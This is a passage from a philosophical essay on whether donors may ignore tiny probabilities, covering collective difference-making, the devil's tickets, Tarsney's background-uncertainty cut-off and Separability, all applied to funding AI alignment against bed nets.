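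The other reading keeps the same threshold but applies it to the combined probability across everyone's choices. Each person reasons as if she faced all those choices herself, one after another. This extends Monton's and Nicholas Smith's treatment of one person's choices over time to the choices of many people. It seems the better reading because it lets us count a hundred billion one-cent gifts while still ignoring the mugger, whose victims all depend on the same magic.

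If the funders' combined chance of success is above the threshold, no funder should discount her own contribution to it. Shivani would then give her 1-in-10-billion chance its full weight. She would not treat her gift as if it had the whole field's chance of success, so she could still decide that bed nets were a better use of the money.

### Kosonen's either/or

Kosonen argues that the No Difference Argument fails whether or not Collective Difference-Making is plausible. If it is plausible, Shivani should not ignore her chance of making a difference, because she and the other donors together have a non-negligible one. If it is implausible, probability discounting leads to Each-We Dilemmas and is therefore implausible too. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) defends the same overall conclusion, and this working paper appears to be the latest version of the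 chapter. In the interview, Kosonen is slightly more cautious, saying that State Discounting is "significantly less plausible" without a solution to such cases.

The first half of the argument depends on the field's chance being large enough. Kosonen relies on the 1-in-100,000 estimate for $1 billion. Whether that is negligible depends on the threshold, as the table shows for four collective efforts:

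| Collective effort | Chance of averting the catastrophe | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) | Tarsney (about 1 in 1 billion) | The foundation (1 in 10 million) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Buffon (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, $1 billion, 5% risk | 1 in 2,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Alignment, $1 billion, 0.1% risk | 1 in 100,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
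| Pandemic prevention, $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | Counts | Counts | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Asteroid detection, $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | Counts | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

Someone with Buffon's threshold could therefore accept Collective Difference-Making, fire at the asteroid, and still refuse to fund alignment at the conservative estimate. She would not face an Each-We Dilemma over alignment, because the group's chance is also negligible by her standard. The programme's chance is just above Condorcet's threshold, and Baseline Tail Discounting at that threshold would count about 31% of the programme's expected benefit.

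Kosonen points out that her estimate is conservative, and at a 5% risk the programme passes every threshold in the table. She also accepts that there may be existential risks we can't affect even by acting together, which leaves a gap in her either/or argument. Someone can hold a plausible collective rule and still ignore alignment if their threshold is high enough and their estimate of what the field can do is low enough.

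### Could a defender accept the dilemmas?

The second half of the argument assumes that Each-We Dilemmas make a theory implausible. An act utilitarian might disagree, because she can choose only among her own options, and "everyone fires" is not one of them. If she cannot influence the other operators, it is hard to see why the chance they would all have together should affect her decision.

This is a good reply to the charge that the theory is inconsistent, but it doesn't make the theory's advice look better. Someone who cares only about herself can accept a prisoner's dilemma, because she never aimed to do what was best for the group. The operators do want what is best for the group, and they can all foresee the collision. Nicholas Smith, who considers discounting optional, would allow them to fire, but would also allow them all to do nothing.

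A defender could instead recommend a conditional agreement of the kind Parfit describes, in which each person promises to contribute provided that everyone else makes the same promise. Suppose the twenty foundations with $5 million each draw up an agreement that takes effect only if all of them sign. Each foundation that expects the others to sign now controls whether the whole $100 million goes to alignment. The chance at stake is one in a million, which is above the threshold, so the foundation signs.

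But the agreement has to be binding, because once it takes effect, any foundation that withdrew its money would lose only a 1-in-20-million chance, which it would ignore. Parfit also notes that large groups rarely agree unanimously, so this solution works much better for twenty foundations than for millions of small donors.

A defender can therefore accept the dilemmas, but she has to say that well-meaning people who cannot make binding agreements should sometimes let a preventable disaster happen. That is a serious drawback, though perhaps not a decisive one for someone determined not to pay Pascal's mugger. Even if it persuades her to give up her threshold, she might have other reasons not to fund alignment, such as doubts about the research or a belief that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be.

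### Why other people's choices might matter

Kosonen mentions several possible justifications for Collective Difference-Making, and they have different implications for a donor whose gift is tiny compared with large funders' budgets.

One argument appeals to collective reasons. The philosopher Alexander Dietz, whom Kosonen cites, argues that groups can have reasons to act even if their members have never coordinated and never will. If alignment funders as a group have a reason to avert the catastrophe, each funder may have a reason to do their part.

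What one funder contributes may depend on what the others will do anyway. In one of Parfit's examples, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift with their weight and save a hundred miners from a flooded shaft. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten people. If she joined, her equal share of the rescue would be twenty lives, but she should go elsewhere, because the miners will survive without her. If the lift would not rise without her, she should join even if she could save fifty people elsewhere.

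If a large funder would pay for the same project without a small donor and has no other useful work to fund, her gift adds nothing to the field's work. Like the fifth rescuer, she should then help elsewhere, by buying bed nets. But if the large funder would spend the money it saves on another alignment project, her gift still adds to the field's work.

Kosonen also considers the work of Julia Nefsky, who argues that an act can help without making a difference. Nefsky (2016, in *Featured Philosop-her*) observes that people sometimes think of their vote as real progress towards an outcome without imagining that it will decide the result. She thinks they are right about something important, although she does not think that every causal contribution helps.

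Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets two conditions for helping. It must be possible that the outcome will fail to happen at least partly because too few people contribute, and possible that it will happen at least partly because enough do. Suppose passengers are bailing out a sinking ship whose infallible pumps will start just in time to save it. If the passengers remove enough water first, each bucketful is part of the cause of the rescue but does not help, because it was superfluous. Similarly, a large funder's promise to cover any shortfall would make a small gift superfluous. Without such a promise, Shivani's gift could help even if the field would have succeeded without it.

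This seems to explain why she should care about the field's chance, but not how much. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, argue that the strength of a reason to contribute should be proportional to the contribution's expected benefits. Otherwise we could not compare the many joint efforts we might support. They discuss an example of Nefsky's in which three people want to feed two starving hikers from a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One person has a $5 bill, another a $10 bill and the third a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter doesn't buy a fourth, so its owner has little if any reason to put it in.

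If Nye and colleagues are right, Shivani's reason to give is proportional to a chance of 1 in 10 billion. Someone who applies a threshold to that chance will again conclude that she has no reason to give. So the idea of helping does not replace the threshold rule without some other measure of how much a gift helps. Asker objects that Nefsky's account fails by the standards Nefsky applies to its rivals, including that the reason must be strong enough to outweigh minor inconvenience. Kosonen is also unsure whether Nefsky would apply the account to Asteroid, where each launch has its own small chance of success, independent of the others.

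Rule-consequentialism is a simpler view, which tells people to follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best consequences. Kosonen presumes that one such rule is to reduce existential risks. But a good rule would have to account for how much money the field could use. If ten million people each gave $10,000, alignment would receive $100 billion, and much of that money might have done more good elsewhere. The act utilitarian can also object again that Shivani can't make everyone else accept the rule.

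The remaining justification comes from evidential decision theory, in which the best act is the one with the best expected outcome conditional on your choosing it. In causal decision theory, its main rival, only the expected effects of the act itself matter. If other donors think as Shivani does, her decision to give is evidence that they will give too, so under evidential decision theory she should reason as if she were choosing for all of them.

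At the conservative rate, reaching a threshold of one in 10 million takes about 1,000 gifts of $10,000. Suppose Shivani knows of 20,000 similar donors, and learning that she will give makes her five percentage points more confident that each of them will. She then expects about 1,000 more gifts, enough to reach the threshold. Her decision is much weaker evidence about a large funder, whose staff use different procedures and have different information. If she thinks her reasoning is unusual, the theory gives her little reason to count anyone else's money. Kosonen accepts that the theory does not solve Each-We Dilemmas when one person's choice is weak evidence about what others will choose.

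### Deciding who belongs to the group

Each of these justifications still needs to specify whose choices to include. Kosonen asks whether children, animals, intelligent aliens and AI systems count as agents. On the evidential view, they count to the extent that they resemble the decision-maker. Another answer is to include only people engaged in the same collective endeavour. In the interview, she suggests the effective altruism movement as an example of a group that could make a non-negligible difference.

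Under Parfit's narrower test, the group that together benefits people is the smallest one whose members would have prevented the benefit if they had all acted differently. He applies the matching test for harm to a case where one person poisons a man and a second kills him before the poison takes effect. The man would have lived if those two and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not part of the group that harmed him, because the smallest such group is the first two. In alignment, the test might exclude small donors. If a few large funders could have prevented success by withholding their money, they could be the whole group.

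Donors also have to estimate what the rest of the group will do. In 2022, Kosonen named Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as someone whose donations might give him a non-negligible chance of affecting existential risk. FTX went bankrupt that November. A small donor who had relied on his future giving to raise the field's chance of success above her threshold would have had to recalculate.

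Kosonen replies that many theories have trouble when people know little about others' choices, but admits that the problem may be worse for this one. Suppose an agent thinks there is a tiny probability that countless others face choices like hers. Either way of treating that probability supports itself, because if she ignores it, the group she considers is small and she seems right to ignore small chances, whereas if she takes it seriously, the group is enormous and she seems right to count them.

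She also leaves open whether it is enough for many people to face similar choices, or whether they must be willing to act on small chances as well. This matters in Asteroid, because an operator who fires alone has only a 1-in-20-million chance of saving anyone. It is also unclear what to do when people disagree about the odds. Two funders could make the same grant, with one putting the field's chance of success at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 50 million.

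### Separability and distant planets

Including more people also conflicts with Separability, the principle that the ranking of options here does not depend on what happens in places they cannot affect. Let X and Y be prospects for our part of the world, let Z be a prospect for a distant galaxy, and let ⊕ combine the two. Separability then requires that

X ≻ Y if and only if X ⊕ Z ≻ Y ⊕ Z

and that the same holds when the distant prospects vary and ours stays fixed. Under Collective Difference-Making, whether a person should take a long shot here can depend on how many people in that galaxy are considering one.

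Kosonen illustrates the problem with Asteroid 2. Asteroids are heading for many planets, and each planet has one defence system with a tiny chance of stopping its own asteroid. With 60 million planets and the same odds as before, there is a 95% chance of saving at least one planet if every system fires. But if the inhabitants of each planet consider only their own system, they will ignore its tiny chance of success and not fire, so every planet will be hit. Counting the other planets avoids this result, but it makes a decision on Earth depend on planets that the decision cannot affect.

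She concludes that counting more people reduces the Each-We Dilemmas we face with those we leave out, but makes us violate Separability more often. If we count everyone in a very large universe, we may hardly ever ignore a small probability. Kosonen notes that violations of Separability are hard to avoid in any case. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must give up either Separability or stochastic dominance. Russell shows that the two principles conflict even if we don't reject fanaticism, provided that a large enough improvement in one place can always compensate for making things worse in another.

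Alignment funders can avoid the strangest of these results, because they are all trying to prevent the same catastrophe on the same planet. If Shivani counts only their choices, she doesn't need to know whether anyone in another galaxy faces a similar danger. She must then accept the result in Asteroid 2, where every planet does nothing. This seems easier to accept than the collision in Asteroid, where each operator had a chance of saving everyone, because in Asteroid 2 no planet's launch could have protected another.

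## Whether any fixed threshold can be defended

After deciding whose choices to count, a funder must still decide how small a combined chance she may ignore. Several philosophers argue that any fixed threshold commits her to choices that look plainly wrong.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of ten years. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks much better than the last.

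| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | About 50% |
| 16,110 | 10^16,110 | Just over 1 in 10 million |
| 16,111 | 10^16,111 | Just under 1 in 10 million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

After 50,000 trades you will almost certainly die that night. If each ticket is better than the one before, and betterness is transitive (A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C), then the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory that accepts this reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. A timid theory holds that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in probability. The only other way to avoid recklessness is to deny transitivity. The argument does not depend on the devil's exact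 numbers, since he can make each drop as slight as he likes and offer more trades.

Someone with a threshold of one in 10 million is timid, but only at the threshold. If she otherwise maximises expected value, she accepts the first 16,110 trades and refuses the next. By then she has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for a ticket that will almost certainly be worthless. The trade she refuses would lower her chance by only one in 10 billion, the same probability that she ignores when assessing Shivani's possible gift to alignment. She would refuse even if the devil multiplied the prize by a googolplex instead of ten. A different threshold would only change which trade she refuses. Under Tail Discounting, she stops one trade sooner.

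She might say that a slight drop in the chance of an enormous prize is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle that has a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A second machine saves 10,000, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999, which is surely an improvement. A third saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions, and so on. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each change is an improvement, a large enough prize can make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9%.

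When the probability is near her threshold, she must reject the first of these improvements. Suppose the raffle's chance is 1.005 in 10 million. The original machine counts, because its chance of saving 1,000 lives is above the threshold. The better machine has a 0.995-in-10-million chance of saving 10,000 lives and a much smaller chance of saving 999, so under Naive Discounting she ignores both chances and considers the machine worthless. Under Tail Discounting, she also ranks it below the original machine.

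### Adding up the small drops

*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a response to the 2025 volume *Essays on Longtermism*, tries to defend thresholds against the argument about the devil's tickets. It proposes that you ignore any drop in probability smaller than your threshold, but keep a running total of the drops you have ignored. Once the total exceeds the threshold, you count all of it. You also refuse any ticket whose probability of paying out is below the threshold. The essay claims that this avoids both timidity and fanaticism.

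Using a running total doesn't seem to avoid timidity. With a threshold of one in 10 million, it makes no difference to the first 9,200 or so trades, because each drop in probability is larger than the threshold and ordinary expected-value reasoning approves the trade anyway. After that, the drops are small enough to ignore and the prize still grows tenfold each time, so you keep accepting. You then refuse trade 16,111 for the same reason as before. The essay calls the preference for any prospect above the threshold over any below it "more of a feature than a bug". A defender of thresholds can reasonably say that, but it means accepting timidity.

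The essay also recommends reducing the weight of a probability gradually to zero, as Monton suggests. This removes the sudden jump at the threshold. But some trade will still replace a ticket that has a little weight with one that has none, and no finite prize can make up for that. If the weight never reached zero, a large enough prize would outweigh any certain good, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, unless there were a limit on how good a prize could be.

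A running total also, oddly, can make a person's choices depend on her past trades. Suppose two people with the same values hold identical tickets, and each can lower her chance of winning by 0.6 in 10 million in return for a slightly larger prize. One of them accepted a similar trade yesterday, so this one would bring her total to 1.2 in 10 million, which she has to count. The other ignores the drop and accepts, so the two may choose differently.

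A reader of the essay raises the town councils' problem again: if eight billion people each accept a one-in-a-million chance of agony to avoid a trivial inconvenience, about 8,000 of them will suffer it. The author replies that everyone has acted rationally and the 8,000 are unlucky, but is more inclined to combine the chances if each person could accept the inconvenience to protect someone else. Alignment grants are meant to protect other people, so even on this defence a donor has some reason to add her chance to other donors' chances.

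### Ignoring small differences leads in a circle

The devil's tickets offer a small chance of a prize and otherwise nothing, whereas a research grant usually makes a small change to a probability that is already substantial. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that anyone who objects to long shots will want to resist these small changes too, and so needs a stronger principle, which he calls General Anti-Fanaticism. Under this principle, there is a sure improvement and a small probability such that the sure improvement is always better than shifting that probability or less from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the two outcomes are. A programme officer needs a principle like this if she wants to reject every sufficiently small alignment grant, whatever the risk of catastrophe.

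Tarsney proves that this principle conflicts with three others, all of them hard to deny:

- Acyclicity: if you prefer each option in a series to the one before, you do not prefer the first to the last.
- Minimal Dominance: you prefer the certainty of a better outcome to the certainty of a worse one.
- No Best Outcome: every outcome could be better. (The argument about losses assumes instead that every outcome could be worse.)

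His proof works for a threshold of any size. With an unrealistic threshold of 25%, it needs only four equally likely states. The numbers here are years of happy life:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each option gives one more year than the option above it in three of the states and four fewer in the fourth. Someone who ignores a 25% chance of losing four years will therefore prefer each option to the one above it, and trade all the way from P0 to P4. But P0 gives five years for certain and P4 gives four, so she also prefers P0 to P4, which makes her preferences circular.

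With a threshold of one in 10 million, the table would have 10 million states. At each step she would almost certainly gain a year, and she would ignore the one-in-10-million chance of losing 10 million years instead. After 10 million steps, she would be certain to have one year less than she started with.

Tarsney thinks the length of these circles makes them less of a problem. Someone who ignores differences in probability below one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) need not have any circle shorter than a quadrillion steps, so she would be hard to exploit. But if the foundation accepts the treasurer's thousand cancellations, it completes a much shorter circle.

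Tail Discounting avoids these circles, but only because it counts small changes such as Shivani's almost in full. Tarsney therefore describes another rule, Quantile Discounting, for people who want to ignore such changes consistently. It lines up each option's possible results from worst to best and compares the two options position by position. If one option is better over a large enough part of the range and worse over no more than a fraction t, that option wins, however much worse it is in that fraction. A sure benefit always beats a small enough reduction in the risk of catastrophe. But Quantile Discounting produces these circles, so Tarsney doesn't recommend it.

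### Having no preference

Tarsney recommends a middle position in which people who dislike fanaticism allow incomplete preferences. This means that a person can lack a preference between two options without considering them equally good. A funder could then choose bed nets over a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe, or the reverse, without accepting a general rule that requires either choice.

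To avoid a sure loss, she lets her past choices constrain her later ones. Suppose her only initial preference among the options in the table is for P0 over P4. Each time she trades one option for another, she commits herself to treating the new one as at least as good as the old one. By the time she reaches P3, she is committed to treating it as at least as good as P0, and therefore as better than P4, so she refuses the last trade.

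This keeps her consistent, but it can lead her to a strange choice. P3 has a three-in-four chance of giving her two years fewer than P0. In the version with 10 million states, she would stop with two years fewer than she started with, unless a one-in-10-million chance brought her nearly 10 million extra years. She set out to avoid long shots, but would end up accepting one that gives her fewer years in expectation than she started with. Tarsney accepts that following this policy as far as consistency permits might be unreasonable, though he thinks it is not obviously irrational.

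A board that adopts the middle position also gets little help with the decision it wanted a threshold to settle. Under the theory, it may either fund the $100,000 grant or turn it down, unless its earlier choices rule out one of those options.

Tarsney's argument does not establish fanaticism, however. To reach even a weak form of it, he has to assume that people can always rank any two options, an assumption he is inclined to reject. The weak form is also compatible with an upper limit on how good an outcome can be.

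### A cut-off that comes from background uncertainty

Tarsney's suggested threshold of about one in a billion comes from a different line of thought. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) asks how much stochastic dominance alone can explain. Option O dominates option P if Pr(O ≥ x) ≥ Pr(P ≥ x) for every total x, with a strict inequality for some x. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. The first ticket can turn out worse, but it gives the same chance of at least $1 and a better chance of at least $2. Nearly all decision theorists agree that people should not choose dominated options. Tarsney proposes that this is the only requirement, so people may choose any undominated option.

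A rule that forbids only stochastically dominated options looks far too permissive. If all that matters is how many lives you save, it lets you choose a 51% chance of saving ten over a 50% chance of saving a thousand. Tarsney answers that people who care about the total value in the world are very uncertain how much it contains whatever they do. He argues that this background uncertainty can make one option dominate another even when neither would dominate in isolation.

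His example is Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 and otherwise none. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 150 years, but neither option dominates, so he may choose either. Now suppose he also has a box that will later add or subtract a random number of happy years, whichever option he picks. If his total is negative, he will live that many unhappy years instead. Half the box's possible numbers by probability lie within 10,000 of zero, and the rest may be very much larger. The table gives his chances of reaching three different totals, calculated from the distribution Tarsney specifies:

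| Total years | With the certain 100 | With the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than 10,000 unhappy years | 75.16% | 75.22% |
| At least 100 happy years | 50.00% | 50.16% |
| At least 10,000 happy years | 25.16% | 25.26% |

The gamble gives a better chance of every possible total, including the 100 years that seemed to make the safe option attractive. So Methuselah should take the gamble.

The gamble dominates because it is more likely to bring him to any given total. The certain 100 years are enough only if the box would leave him less than 100 years short, while winning the gamble is enough if he is anywhere up to 1,500 years short. That range is fifteen times as wide, and he wins a tenth of the time. Since the box's numbers are spread very thinly, the gamble brings him to the total about one and a half times as often, which is also the ratio of the two expected values. With enough background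 uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value always comes to dominate, provided the distribution's tails don't thin out too quickly. Tarsney argues that ours don't, because we know so little about the size of the universe and what lives in it.

For any fixed amount of uncertainty, though, enlarging the prize helps only up to a point. Once the prize is much larger than the whole spread of background possibilities, winning already takes you to almost any total from almost any starting point, so a larger prize hardly helps and only the odds matter. Tarsney illustrates this by comparing doing nothing with a gamble that has a 50% chance of causing one death. He assumes a 95% chance that the background total lies within 500 lives of zero. If the prize is saving two lives, the gamble has the higher expected value when the chance of winning exceeds 25%, and it dominates at about 25.2%.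 If the prize is saving 2,000 lives, those thresholds are 0.025% and about 0.3%.

For a choice between saving one life for certain and a long shot at an astronomical prize, the cut-off is roughly one divided by the scale of the background uncertainty. Tarsney measures this scale by the width of the narrowest range that has a 50% chance of containing the true total. He thinks one billion lives is a conservative figure, which puts the cut-off at no more than about one in a billion. Extending his estimate to a safe option that saves k lives gives, as an inference,

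cut-off ≈ k ÷ S

where S is the scale of the uncertainty in lives and k is much smaller than S.

Unlike an arbitrarily chosen threshold, this cut-off varies with the stakes and the uncertainty. It also applies to the total probability of a set of outcomes, so dividing a catastrophe into many kinds doesn't bring it below the cut-off. People may still take a gamble whose chance of success falls below it.

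### What happens in distant places

It seems absurd that a choice about research should depend on how many people live in other galaxies, and Separability rules out such dependence. Tarsney replies that an impartial donor is in Methuselah's position. She cares about the total, so it doesn't matter to her whether the uncertain part comes from a box or a distant planet.

Ordinary thresholds can violate Separability too, often with worse results. In a case adapted from Beckstead and Thomas, a distant galaxy has a 0.999-in-10-million chance of containing a billion happy lives, whatever we do. We can either create a billion happy lives here with a probability of 0.002 in 10 million, only if the distant lives do not exist, or create a trillion with a probability of 0.999 in 10 million, only if the distant lives do exist. Creating the trillion is obviously better, because it offers a thousand times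 as many lives at about 500 times the probability. But someone who applies Tail Discounting to the total, with t at one in 10 million, chooses the billion, because that raises the chance that there will be any happy lives to 1.001 in 10 million, just above her threshold. The other option leaves that chance at 0.999 in 10 million, just below it.

Wilkinson argues that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces a problem like this. Suppose that, at some odds, a person would never give up a guaranteed good for a long shot, however large the prize. If she is uncertain enough about a distant place, unconnected with either option, and the prize is large enough, then by Tarsney's reasoning the long shot plus this background uncertainty stochastically dominates the safe option plus the same uncertainty. She then violates stochastic dominance if she still prefers the safe option, and Separability if she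 switches.

Switching has another strange consequence, which Russell describes in his account of Wilkinson's argument. Suppose someone chooses the long shot because she is uncertain how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. If archaeologists settled the question, she would add the same known amount to both options and again think the long shot no better. She knows in advance that this would happen whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

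But Russell shows that fanatics have the same trouble. Suppose a fanatic must choose between two independent St Petersburg games, one of which pays one coin more at every stage. The better-paying game stochastically dominates the other, so she should choose it. But whatever finite prize it pays, she would then prefer to swap that prize for the other game, which is still unplayed and has infinite expected value. She therefore knows in advance that she will change her mind, whatever she learns. Russell proves that fanaticism is inconsistent with accepting both stochastic dominance and a ban on such reversals, although Wilkinson's argument relies on both.

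In Russell's proof that Separability and stochastic dominance conflict with each other, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and also tosses a separate "bonus" coin. Three lotteries create the following numbers of happy lives:

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus coin | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails | Tails |
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
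| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on without end. W offers two, four, eight and so on at the same odds, so it dominates X, and it dominates Y for the same reason. By Separability, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But two copies of W produce 4, 8, 16 and so on, the same total as X and Y together in every state. So the two principles cannot both be true if all that matters is the total number of happy lives.

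This result gives only limited help to people who use a threshold. They can say that Separability fails anyway, but the proof needs lotteries with infinitely many possible results. Russell notes that Separability restricted to lotteries with finitely many results is consistent with stochastic dominance. These two principles still imply fanaticism if improvements in one place can always make up for losses in another. He leaves open whether there is any good reason to accept the restricted principle without the full one. One could also deny the assumption about compensation, perhaps because the value of a galaxy has an upper limit.

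People who accept fanaticism must also accept strange choices. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories imply that any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, is better than any certain finite one. The choices are strange even when the stakes are finite. Using Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10²⁴ future people and a cost of about $4,000 to save a life with bed nets, *Some thoughts on fanaticism* calculates that $4,000 should go to reducing extinction risk instead of bed nets if it lowers that risk by more than one part in 10²⁴.

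### The moving cut-off applied to grants

The foundation can compare its alignment spending with bed nets at $4,000 a life. Its $100,000 grant would buy 25 lives, and its $100 million programme 25,000. If averting extinction would allow 12 trillion future people to live, as Kosonen estimates, both the grant and the programme have far higher expected value than the nets. Whether the foundation must therefore prefer them depends on S. These figures are inferences from Tarsney's approximation, not his own results:

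| Uncertainty about the rest of the world (S) | Cut-off for the grant | Cut-off for the programme | Must the foundation prefer alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion lives | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40,000 | No |
| 25 billion lives | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | Borderline |
| 1 trillion lives | 1 in 40 billion | 1 in 40 million | Yes |

The grant has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting the catastrophe and the programme a one-in-a-million chance, so they reach their cut-offs at the same level of uncertainty. Spending a thousand times as much multiplies both the chance of success and the number of lives the nets would have saved by a thousand. Combining grants therefore has no advantage, and the officer and the board have no reason to disagree.

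A portfolio can even do worse than its parts. If all thousand projects depend on a condition with a probability of 1 in 2 million, the programme's chance of success falls to about 1 in 2.3 million. The foundation would then need to be uncertain by about 58 billion lives, instead of 25 billion, before it had to prefer the programme to bed nets. It also can't straightforwardly count the uncertain success of other alignment projects as part of the background, because Tarsney's result requires the background to be independent of whether the grant succeeds, and projects with a shared condition aren't independent.

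The cut-off keeps falling as S rises, which is the larger difficulty for someone who wants protection from long shots. Tarsney thinks S is probably much more than a billion lives, and he knows of no upper limit from cosmologists on the size of a finite universe. The mugger asks the foundation for $10 at odds of one in 10 quadrillion, and $10 spent on nets saves 0.0025 lives in expectation. Once S passes about 25 trillion lives, the foundation therefore has to prefer paying him to buying nets if his promise is large enough. Tarsney accepts results of this kind because he thinks the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than our intuitions about particular gambles. He argues that if a bet that looks like a mugging turns out to dominate, we have discovered a good reason to take it.
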